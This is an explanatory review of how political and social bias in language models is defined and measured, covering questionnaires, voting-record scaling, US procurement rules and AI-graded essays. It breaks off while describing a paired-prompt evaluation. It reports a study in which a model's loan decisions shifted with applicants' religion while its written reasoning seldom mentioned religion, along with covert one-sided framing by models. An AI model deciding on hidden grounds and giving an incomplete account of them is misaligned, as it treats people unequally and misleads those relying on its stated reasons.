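# Political and social biases in language models: how they are detected and how they affect users

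## What political and social bias means for a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models, and people ask them about political topics such as abortion, taxes and immigration. In the everyday sense, an assistant has a political bias if its answers regularly favour one side, and a social bias if it treats or describes people differently by sex, race, religion or some other group. Researchers study how to detect these biases, how easily someone can deliberately change a model's stated views, and whether the biases or such changes affect what users think and decide. Researchers disagree about what counts as bias, and their answers depend heavily on the definition they use.

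### How an assistant comes to its answers

Developers start with a base model, which learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage. Given the question "Should there be a carbon tax?", a base model may answer it, or it may add four more survey questions, because the passage could be the start of a survey. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good answers. Then people or other AI systems choose which of several answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make that kind of answer more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

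Slant can enter at any of these stages, through the text or through the people who rate the answers. Companies also use the later stages to directly shape how a model handles political topics. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company rewards its model during training for answers that fit a list of written traits. One of them is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The company also writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic found that these instructions can substantially change political answers, though they are not foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own outlook.

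Someone who asks an assistant the same question twice may get different answers, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the software normally draws at random from those probabilities. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model could therefore be neutral on average and still lean in a particular answer. This randomness is easy to remove, though. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set it to its minimum when they questioned 43 models, and repeated runs agreed almost perfectly (a median above 0.95 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement).

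Other causes of variation are harder to remove. A model's answers also vary with the wording of the question and any role that the prompt assigns, such as "you are a voter". *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that a model's political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of answers that depends on the role, the instructions and other choices, rather than a single hidden ideology that could be measured. The phrase "what the model thinks about carbon taxes" is therefore imprecise. A safer word is *stance*, meaning the position a model expresses on one issue in one answer, which doesn't imply that the model believes it.

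### Opinions, slant and the treatment of groups

An assistant that replies "I think a carbon tax is a good idea" is openly stating a political opinion. This is the easiest form of political bias to spot, and a company can train most of it away. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as one of five forms, along with one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, language that dismisses the user's view, and unjustified refusals to discuss politics.

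Those other forms can produce slant, a systematic tendency to favour one political side, even in answers that contain no opinion. Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs defending one position but only bullet points for the opposing one. Every sentence in both answers may be true, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect slant. This is why slant expressed through framing, caveats, emphasis or refusals is called covert bias.

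Social bias concerns people rather than political positions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, play a loan officer. They made two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed between the two versions, the model cited religion in its written reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In the paper's example, the reasoning describes the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other. Earlier studies listed by Aldahoul and colleagues found models that associated Muslims with violence, attached negative attributes to speakers of African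 American English, and matched men and women to stereotyped occupations.

Some readers will not want to call the loan result a bias, because it favours minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word descriptively, to mean any systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question that depends on the task. For example, one of the models they tested on hiring showed a 4-percentage-point preference for candidates with better Spanish, which an employer with Spanish-speaking customers might want. A list of biases in this sense is therefore a list of things to investigate, and some will turn out to be harmless.

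### Biased compared with what

With politics the descriptive sense gets one less far, because a lean is a lean away from something. Suppose a user in the United States asks whether the country should tax carbon emissions, and the assistant replies along these lines:

*Human activity is warming the climate. Supporters think a carbon tax would cut emissions cheaply. Opponents think it would raise household bills and achieve little unless other countries did the same. Which of these matters more depends on your priorities.*

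Many political questionnaires place answers on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or from left to right, with a midpoint. The reply above takes no side, so it lands on the midpoint and counts as unbiased. But the midpoint is also a political position, as Fisher and colleagues argue about moderate views, and it shifts depending on which statements the test includes.

Public opinion is another standard. Suppose 65% of the public favours the tax and 35% opposes it (these figures are invented, as are the approval figures below). A model that mirrored the public would favour the tax in about two out of three answers. An assistant that always declines to choose is less favourable to the tax than the average citizen, so by this standard its reply is tilted against it. The result would change with the country and the year. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray,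 Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for comparing models with the zero point of a test or with the spread of human opinion without arguing that either one is neutral.

Equal treatment means that matching requests from opposing sides get answers of equal depth, quality and willingness, and it can be judged without defining a centre. The reply appears to pass because it gives each side about a sentence. A proper check needs paired prompts that are alike except for the side they concern, such as a request for an essay in favour of the tax and a request for one against it. *Clash of Languages* measures part of the comparison by subtracting the amount of hedging in the answer for a policy from the amount in the answer against it. If the essay against the tax included a reminder about global warming but the essay in favour included no reminder about household bills, the difference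 would be positive and the model would fail, even if its reply to the original question were balanced.

Another way to judge whether a reply is biased is to ask readers on each side whether they approve of it. Suppose 75% of the tax's supporters approve of the reply but only 55% of its opponents do, because the opponents take the first sentence as a sign that the rest will favour the tax. By this measure, the reply leans towards the tax. Stray and colleagues base their definition of neutrality on this kind of approval. Each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one from each side of the issue. They first discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without scoring lower with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between its two scores. For example, an answer that argues for the tax might score 0.80 with supporters and 0.35 with opponents, a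 balanced answer 0.65 and 0.62, and a refusal 0.30 with both. The refusal has no gap, but it is discarded because the balanced answer scores higher with both sides. The balanced answer is then chosen because its gap is smaller than that of the answer that argues for the tax. They define neutrality this way for a practical reason, which is that neutrality exists so that people who disagree can trust the same source.

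The last measure is factual accuracy, and the reply does well on it because its first sentence is true. If that sentence were replaced with "Scientists disagree about whether the climate is warming," the reply would still land on the midpoint, and opponents might well like it more, closing the approval gap, but it would be less accurate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out editorial standards drawn from interviews with senior experts, treats false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure of neutrality. Stray and colleagues try to avoid this problem by limiting their definition to questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and excluding questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. That seems right, but users rarely separate the two so neatly, and answers to questions of value usually depend on answers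 to questions of fact.

So the same four sentences can be rated neutral, tilted against the tax or tilted towards it, without any measurement error. The right standard may also depend on what the user asked for. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, when a user asks for an argument for one side, a faithful answer counts as neutral and a refusal counts as a failure. If a question has a false premise, the answer should correct it without overcorrecting, and if the user asks what one should do, the answer should be balanced and avoid steering them. Even with these distinctions, the final verdict is only "approximate neutrality".

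### The case against the word "neutral"

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible both in theory and in practice. Every way of handling a political topic takes some position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Evasive answers do not help much either. In one of their examples, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant reports only the current share, which a reader may take as an endorsement. There is also no way to verify neutrality from consequences, which are uncertain, or from intentions, which are hidden. Still, Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz to argue that neutrality comes in degrees, and that a developer can get closer to it by various imperfect means.

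Aldahoul and colleagues, a team that includes political scientists, would rather drop the term "political bias." In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be the difference between an answer and neutrality, but nobody has defined neutrality well, which leaves the bias undefined too. Political scientists instead measure ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions. They place a legislator by comparing his or her votes with those of other legislators, without first deciding which position is correct, and researchers can do the same with a model's answers.

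The objection is strong against any study that reports a distance from zero without justifying where zero is set. It does less to settle what people usually want to know, such as whether it is a fault for a model to answer like a moderate Democrat, because deciding that still requires some standard. A record of yes and no votes also captures stances but misses covert bias. Testing for equal treatment avoids most of the difficulty because it compares a model's answers with each other rather than with an ideal centre, but someone must still judge which two requests match.

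### What the US government asks for

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, sets two principles that apply only to models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in its output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. This second principle depends partly on developers' intent, which Fisher and colleagues say an outsider cannot fully discern.

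White House budget director Vought (2025) supplied the details in December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to request from every vendor an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. Neither text sets a score that a model must reach.

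Contract language from autumn 2026 varies by buyer. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its new clause. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, and the government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon, in a memo dated the day after that clause took effect, still calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and offers officials template wording for both principles.

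### How studies express the size of an effect

The simplest unit is the percentage point, the difference between two percentages. If a model approves 50% of loan applications in one version and 53.7% in the other, the difference is 3.7 percentage points. Calling this a 7.4% increase is also correct, since 3.7 is 7.4% of 50, but it makes the difference sound twice as large.

Experimenters who ask people how much they agree with something often report changes in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 0.3 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

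Odds ratios are the easiest to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied. An even split has odds of 1, so an odds ratio of 2.16 raises the odds to 2.16, which is a share of 68% (2.16 divided by 3.16). The share has risen by 18 percentage points, not doubled. The same ratio changes the share by fewer points when it starts near 0% or 100%, raising 10% to about 19% and 90% to about 95%.

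## Questionnaires and voting records

The simplest way to look for slant in a model is to give it a political test written for people and score its answers. Researchers began doing this soon after ChatGPT appeared, and much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from such tests. They are easy to run and allow comparisons among dozens of models, but the results depend on easily overlooked choices, starting with how answers are converted into a position on a scale.

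### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". For each statement, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website computes a weighted sum of the answers and returns two coordinates between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, researchers send it each statement with the four options, usually with an instruction to pick exactly one, and enter its choices on the website.

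The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They fitted a formula to 322 of the results, and it predicted the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Only 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one and one affects neither. To make up for this, each economic statement weighs more on average. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social coordinate by 0.47 points for a social one.

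With this scoring, a respondent who answers at random lands, on average, at the centre, just like a thoughtful moderate. A respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", lands at about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, and so looks distinctly authoritarian despite ignoring every statement.

The early results mostly agreed. In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte reported that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", and Motoki and colleagues also placed it in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted 12 studies that had given the test to a language model by February 2024. All of them tested some version of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, and only five tested anything else. In *Measuring Political Preferences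 in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) covered more models and gave each of them this test and two similar ones ten times. On average, the chat assistants scored left of centre on both axes.

### Comparison with public opinion

A score left of centre is left of the point the test's designers chose as zero. Debevc and colleagues note that the statements and weights seem to have changed little since 2001, and see no reason to treat the centre as the average view of any present-day public. Comparing a model's answers with people's survey answers avoids this problem.

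*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, together with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. People answer each question differently, so the researchers needed a distribution of answers from the model too. They took the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, excluded refusals, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

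They then had to measure how far apart two spreads are. Many standard measures ignore the order of the options. If everyone in the public answers "a great deal", such a measure treats a model that answers "a fair amount" as no closer than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least effort needed to turn one spread into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs the size of the share times the number of steps it moves. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so they defined the score for a question as

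1 − WD / (N − 1)

and averaged it over all questions. A score of 1 means that the spreads are identical.

Suppose a question has four ordered options, and the public's answers split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among them, while the model's split 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The model's share on the first option is 0.3 higher than the public's. Moving 0.1 of that by one step, 0.1 by two steps and 0.1 by three steps reproduces the public's answers. The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. The table adds two other invented models.

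| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model in the example | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Model that always picks option 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that picks at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that always gives the most popular answer scores worst, and the one that guesses scores best. This is because the measure gives higher scores to models whose answers are as divided as the public's. A model's score with the public as a whole is not evidence that it leans to either side. Detecting a lean requires comparing its scores for different groups.

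The results come from nine models available by early 2023. An early base model, ada, scored 0.811 for closeness to very conservative Americans and 0.791 for closeness to very liberal ones. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it was closer to liberals than to conservatives. It was further from both groups than ada was, partly because it tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of people would do. Its lean also varied by topic: it was generally liberal but expressed conservative views on religion.

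Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against simply maximizing a model's score for matching public opinion. A close match may be undesirable on some questions, and no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on an issue like abortion.

### Positions inferred from votes

Political scientists place legislators by ideal-point scaling, which infers positions from who votes with whom. Suppose Ann votes for two bills, Bob votes for only the first, and Carol votes against both. If they are lined up in that order, a single point on the line separates supporters from opponents on each bill. The point falls between Bob and Carol on the first bill and between Ann and Bob on the second. If Carol stood in the middle, no single point could separate the first bill's two supporters from its one opponent. With hundreds of legislators and votes, a computer searches for the positions that best fit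 the record. Researchers then check where well-known members ended up to see which end is the left.

Researchers can also include a model in this kind of analysis as another voter. Aldahoul and colleagues asked their 43 models to vote as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards. They also asked the models to decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices and to answer, as voters, 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. For the survey answers, they used a related method that finds the single dimension along which people's answers differ most.

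How liberal the models appeared depended on the group they were compared with. Among legislators, most models were moderate on the main dimension separating the parties, but most were more liberal than the median Democrat on a second dimension, usually associated with civil rights. Among the justices, every model was to the left of Chief Justice Roberts, and a few were to the left of every sitting or former justice in the comparison. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average person who identifies weakly as a Democrat, and the most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

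The models' left-right order changed too. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative when it voted on bills and among the most liberal when it answered the voter survey. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. So whether one model is to the left of another can depend on the set of questions used.

Some of the apparent moderation may come from models failing to identify which vote belonged to which side, since the text of a bill or court case often does not make this clear. On the court cases, the typical model matched the majority of Republican-appointed justices about as often as the majority of Democratic-appointed ones. Its votes on bills were also more scattered than those of real legislators. The lean was clearest on the survey questions, which are plainer.

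Aldahoul and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a moderate average can hide strong positions that offset each other. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models they examined most closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate. Such differences matter to anyone who asks about a single issue. The team later used the models' positions on each topic to choose models for an experiment on persuasion.

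However, the offsetting is lopsided. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The researchers also coded each survey answer as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, and computed the variance. It is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they split evenly. Models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82% of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73%. On these questions, models were less mixed than ordinary voters. Most had a liberal profile with some exceptions, and few balanced liberal extremes with conservative ones.

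### Motions in European parliaments

American votes reflect a two-party system. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) studied countries with many parties in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They collected 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones, along with each party's vote. They showed models only the part of a motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language, and asked for a vote for or against (the Spanish version also allowed abstention). The models were older and mostly small, and the best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

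In all three countries, models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties. In the Netherlands, for example, they agreed least with the far-right PVV and FvD. These figures don't measure ideology alone, because a model that tends to vote for every motion will agree most with the parties that support the most motions.

The researchers also placed the models on an existing map of political scientists' party ratings, using a formula they had fitted to predict a party's rating from its votes. The Dutch results were less clear here. The models landed in the centre-left on economics, but on cultural questions they scored around 5 to 6, close to the Christian democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. A possible reason is that a formula fitted to parties that vote consistently places an inconsistent voter near the middle, which would make the models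 look more moderate than they are, as in the court cases.

The more original part of the study tests for bias toward named parties. Chen and colleagues presented each motion again with "from" and a party's name added, once for every party in the parliament, and measured how the model's support changed. If a model votes for 60% of the motions when no party is named and 52% when the same motions are attributed to the PVV, its index for the PVV is −8. Like paired prompts, this test does not require defining an ideological centre.

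Naming a right-wing party as a motion's sponsor often lowered support for the motion. The effect was strongest and most consistent for conservative and far-right parties, including the PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox, and GPT-4o mini showed it in all three countries. When naming a party raised support, the effect was weaker and less related to ideology. Some exceptions look more like quirks of particular models. Mistral-7B became less favourable to motions from nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 7B became more favourable to motions from most parties in all three countries. Changing a vote because of the sponsor is not irrational in itself, since a party's name gives some information about what a motion is meant to achieve. But the proposed action is identical, and a user who asks for an assessment of a proposal would probably not expect the answer to depend on its sponsor.

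### The objection to forced answers

All these methods ask a model to choose from a short list of positions, which users rarely ask it to do. Röttger and colleagues centred their critique on this mismatch. Ten of the 12 earlier studies had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options on the Political Compass Test. When Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that instruction, three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements.

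The researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95% of them the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6% were refusals to answer. Such replies are invalid on the Political Compass Test, although many people would consider them the best way for an assistant to respond.

Some earlier researchers defended forcing models to choose an answer as a way to bring out biases they would otherwise hide. Röttger and colleagues reply that a side taken only under pressure is poor evidence of a model's normal behaviour unless forced answers are first shown to predict what the model writes when it is free to choose. Compliance also varied with the model and the kind of pressure. The Llama 2 models complied when told to answer only with a label, but mostly stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose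 their job. The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts.

The wording of the question also affected the results. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question with nearly the same meaning, and tried them on two models that usually answered. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state your opinion". This shift of about 3 points is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

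The order of the options can matter even more than the wording. When Aldahoul and colleagues tested the base version of the model Mistral Nemo, it chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first on every policy question. If they had used only one order, its answers would have looked like a complete set of political opinions. They dropped the model from their analysis.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, add that the Political Compass Test is not a scientifically valid survey instrument. They designed a measure based on political science theory, varied the prompts, and automatically classified the stances in 88,110 responses from 11 models. Compared with this measure, the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Their own measurements were often unstable too, but instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left.

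### One test in 300 versions

If a single run of a test is unreliable, researchers can run many versions and study how the results vary. Debevc and colleagues did this with eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the instruction, the order and labels of the options, and several other features. This gave 134,400 possible combinations for a model with an assigned persona. They drew 300 combinations that covered every setting about evenly, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four answers.

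This let them separate two kinds of noise. Let C be the model's coordinate on one axis and s the version of the test. Then

total variance of C = average over s of Var(C given s) + variance over s of the mean of C given s

The first term is the model's uncertainty within one version. If it gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45%, its score could easily have been different. The second term is the effect of changing the version. The researchers divided this effect among language, instruction and the other features, plus a remainder that none of these explained.

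Language was one of the largest influences, often shifting a compass coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The phrasing of the instruction, the format and order of the answers, and the persona description also had noticeable effects. Compressing the model to save memory had the least effect. The shifts from language did not follow a simple divide between widely and less widely spoken languages, and personas usually kept their relative positions on the compass. Debevc and colleagues therefore think the models represent political positions in roughly the same way in every language, with some drift, and they do not take the differences as evidence that a model adapts to each culture.

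Debevc and colleagues also found that setting a model's randomness to the minimum, a common remedy for noise, leaves the total noise roughly unchanged in the larger models. At that setting, a model that is almost evenly split between two answers gives only the one it slightly favors, and a trivial change in the prompt can switch it to the other. Near-perfect agreement between repeated runs, like that reported by Aldahoul and colleagues, is therefore little evidence that the answers would stay the same if the wording changed.

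When the researchers averaged over all the versions, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian, while the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre. To check whether it was moderate, they counted its answers and found that 50% pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the share that guessing would produce, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model. The small model scored near the centre because its answers had no consistent relation to the statements. Rozado suspected something similar of base models, which also scored near the centre on his tests but often answered incoherently.

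Personas changed the larger models' scores substantially. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.42 as a Marxist. When the researchers asked the largest Gemma model to be a centrist, its answers became milder but mostly stayed on the same side. On economic statements, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

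The hardest persona for the models was the authoritarian left. On average across all models except the smallest, 74% of economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction. A search of the models' written explanations found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of cases, so refusals can't explain the lower figure. In one reply, Gemma 3 27B stayed in character and rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The website counts that answer as libertarian, so part of the failure may come from how the test defines "authoritarian".

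Other evidence suggests that the social axis has the wrong label. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two other questionnaires. The economic scores agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. But the compass's social score had almost no correlation with another test's measure of attitudes to authority (0.03) and a strong correlation with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). A "libertarian" score on the compass therefore probably means that a model gives progressive answers about topics like sex and religion, and is weak evidence that the model favours a less powerful state.

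### How much survives rewording

Defenders of these tests accept that individual answers change but argue that the overall pattern does not. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their voter survey with different instructions, such as by replacing "pretend you are a U.S. voter" with "imagine" or dropping the role. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they are identical. Among the 33 models that answered most questions under every wording, kappa averaged about 0.7, both with the reworded roles and with no role. When told to answer "as an LLM", several models declined to take positions, but kappa for the rest stayed above 0.6.

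If support and opposition are equally common, a kappa of 0.7 means that 85% of the answers stay the same, so about 14 of the 92 answers in this check would change. Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which seems a little strong for the answer to any single question. The description is more reasonable for the overall position, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with parliamentary motions. New wordings occasionally changed small models' individual votes, but the models' general alignment with parties remained.

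Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models' positions stay stable when the wording changes. They gave seven newer models ten wordings derived from those of Röttger and colleagues. Differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variance on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and 94.8% on the social axis, while wording accounted for about half a percent on each.

This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a share of variance depends on how different the tested models are. If two models are 8 points apart, a 1-point shift from rewording hardly matters, but if they are half a point apart, the same shift can reverse their order. The results also come from different models, and newer ones may be less sensitive to rewording. Rewording is therefore a serious problem for precise coordinates and close rankings, but a small one for telling apart models that differ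 a lot.

The objection to forced answers is harder to address, because a reworded multiple-choice question still forces a choice. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that much of the research has poor methods, but argues that so many papers reporting the same lean must be right. The number of papers is weak evidence when most of them share the same flaw and nearly all the early ones tested the same model. Stronger evidence comes from quite different instruments that find the same lean, including public-opinion surveys and motions from three parliaments. Together they make it very likely that most chat models lean left *when they have to choose*, but they don't show how much of that lean reaches someone who asks an ordinary question.

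### What the tests are still good for

The tests work best for comparing models when everything else stays the same. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test for this purpose, as a consistent and manageable way to study many models or personas at once, while accepting that it misses the nuance of free answers. A developer could also run a few hundred versions of a test before and after an update to see whether the model's answers have shifted. With only one run before and one after, a shift of a point or two could easily be noise.

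Tests that use survey questions or votes can also show the topics on which a model's positions are far from a particular group's. A finding that a model is to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare but not on gun control is more useful than a single coordinate on a political scale, because a developer can use it to decide which topics to examine next.

The scores are much less useful for predicting what a model will do in other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models judge the political slant of 1,063 news articles and found no significant relationship between a model's test scores and its errors, though with so few models they could have missed a moderate one. Debevc and colleagues found that personas that moved a model several points on the compass had modest effects on how it detected hate speech. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models on the kinds of requests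 users actually make and limit their conclusions to those uses. For a chatbot that discusses politics, that means letting it answer in its own words and then finding a way to score the text.

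## Open-ended answers scored by AI graders

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, an essay or a speech has to be read by someone who can judge whether it is biased. People can do this for a few hundred texts, but for a hundred thousand, researchers use a grader, a second language model that scores each text against written criteria. This lets them test models on realistic requests, but every score then depends on the grader, which may be biased itself.

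Realistic requests can reveal behavior that a questionnaire misses. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that a model can look neutral on a left-right scale and still use pro-environmental language about climate and tough language about gangs. It may also refuse to write a persuasive post on an issue but agree to write a policy memo on it.

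### How a request becomes a score

The usual method has five steps: choose topics, collect templates for requests, gather a model's answers, grade them, and combine the grades into a score. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took particular care over the first two steps in *IssueBench*. They started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They removed those that were not in English or were plainly not about politics, such as programming questions, then used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,000 that concerned political issues. They grouped similar messages by computer and reviewed the groups by hand to arrive at 212 issues, ranging from the Yugoslav Wars to the regulation of cryptocurrency.

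To make the templates, four graduate students took the messages that asked for help with writing, replaced the topic with a blank and cut any words that expressed a stance. They kept everything else, including the spelling, so a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has three framings, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", so the full set contains 2,490,576 prompts (212 × 3 × 3,916). The researchers used a sample of 1,000 templates for their own tests.

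There is good reason to use such large numbers. In *Clash of Languages*, 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages, and the researchers measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its own arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was among texts by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language, for which the researchers had changed only the phrasing of the request. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not change this. A score based on one request per topic would therefore mostly reflect the wording of that request.

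The grader then labels each answer. Röttger and colleagues used five labels for stance ("only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral or ambivalent", "mostly con" and "only con") and a sixth for refusals. To choose a grader, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreeing on only 14, and compared the labels from 13 language models with their own. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same. It almost never labelled a "pro" answer as "con".

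The last step is to combine the labels. Bruinsma and colleagues count "only pro" as +2, "mostly pro" as +1, neutral as 0, and the two negative labels as −1 and −2, and take the average. For example, they gave Grok 4.3 77 neutrally framed writing requests about the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. It refused three. The grader labelled 11 of the other texts "only pro", one "mostly pro", 25 neutral, 17 "mostly con" and 20 "only con". The average is

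(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The number shows that Grok leaned against the proposal but, like an average questionnaire score, it hides how much the texts varied.

### Matching requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's evaluation, published in November 2025, measures whether a model treats the two sides of a political issue alike, rather than which stance it takes. It has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One request in a pair might ask for an essay arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay arguing for the Republicans'. Other tasks include stories, jokes and assessments of the evidence.

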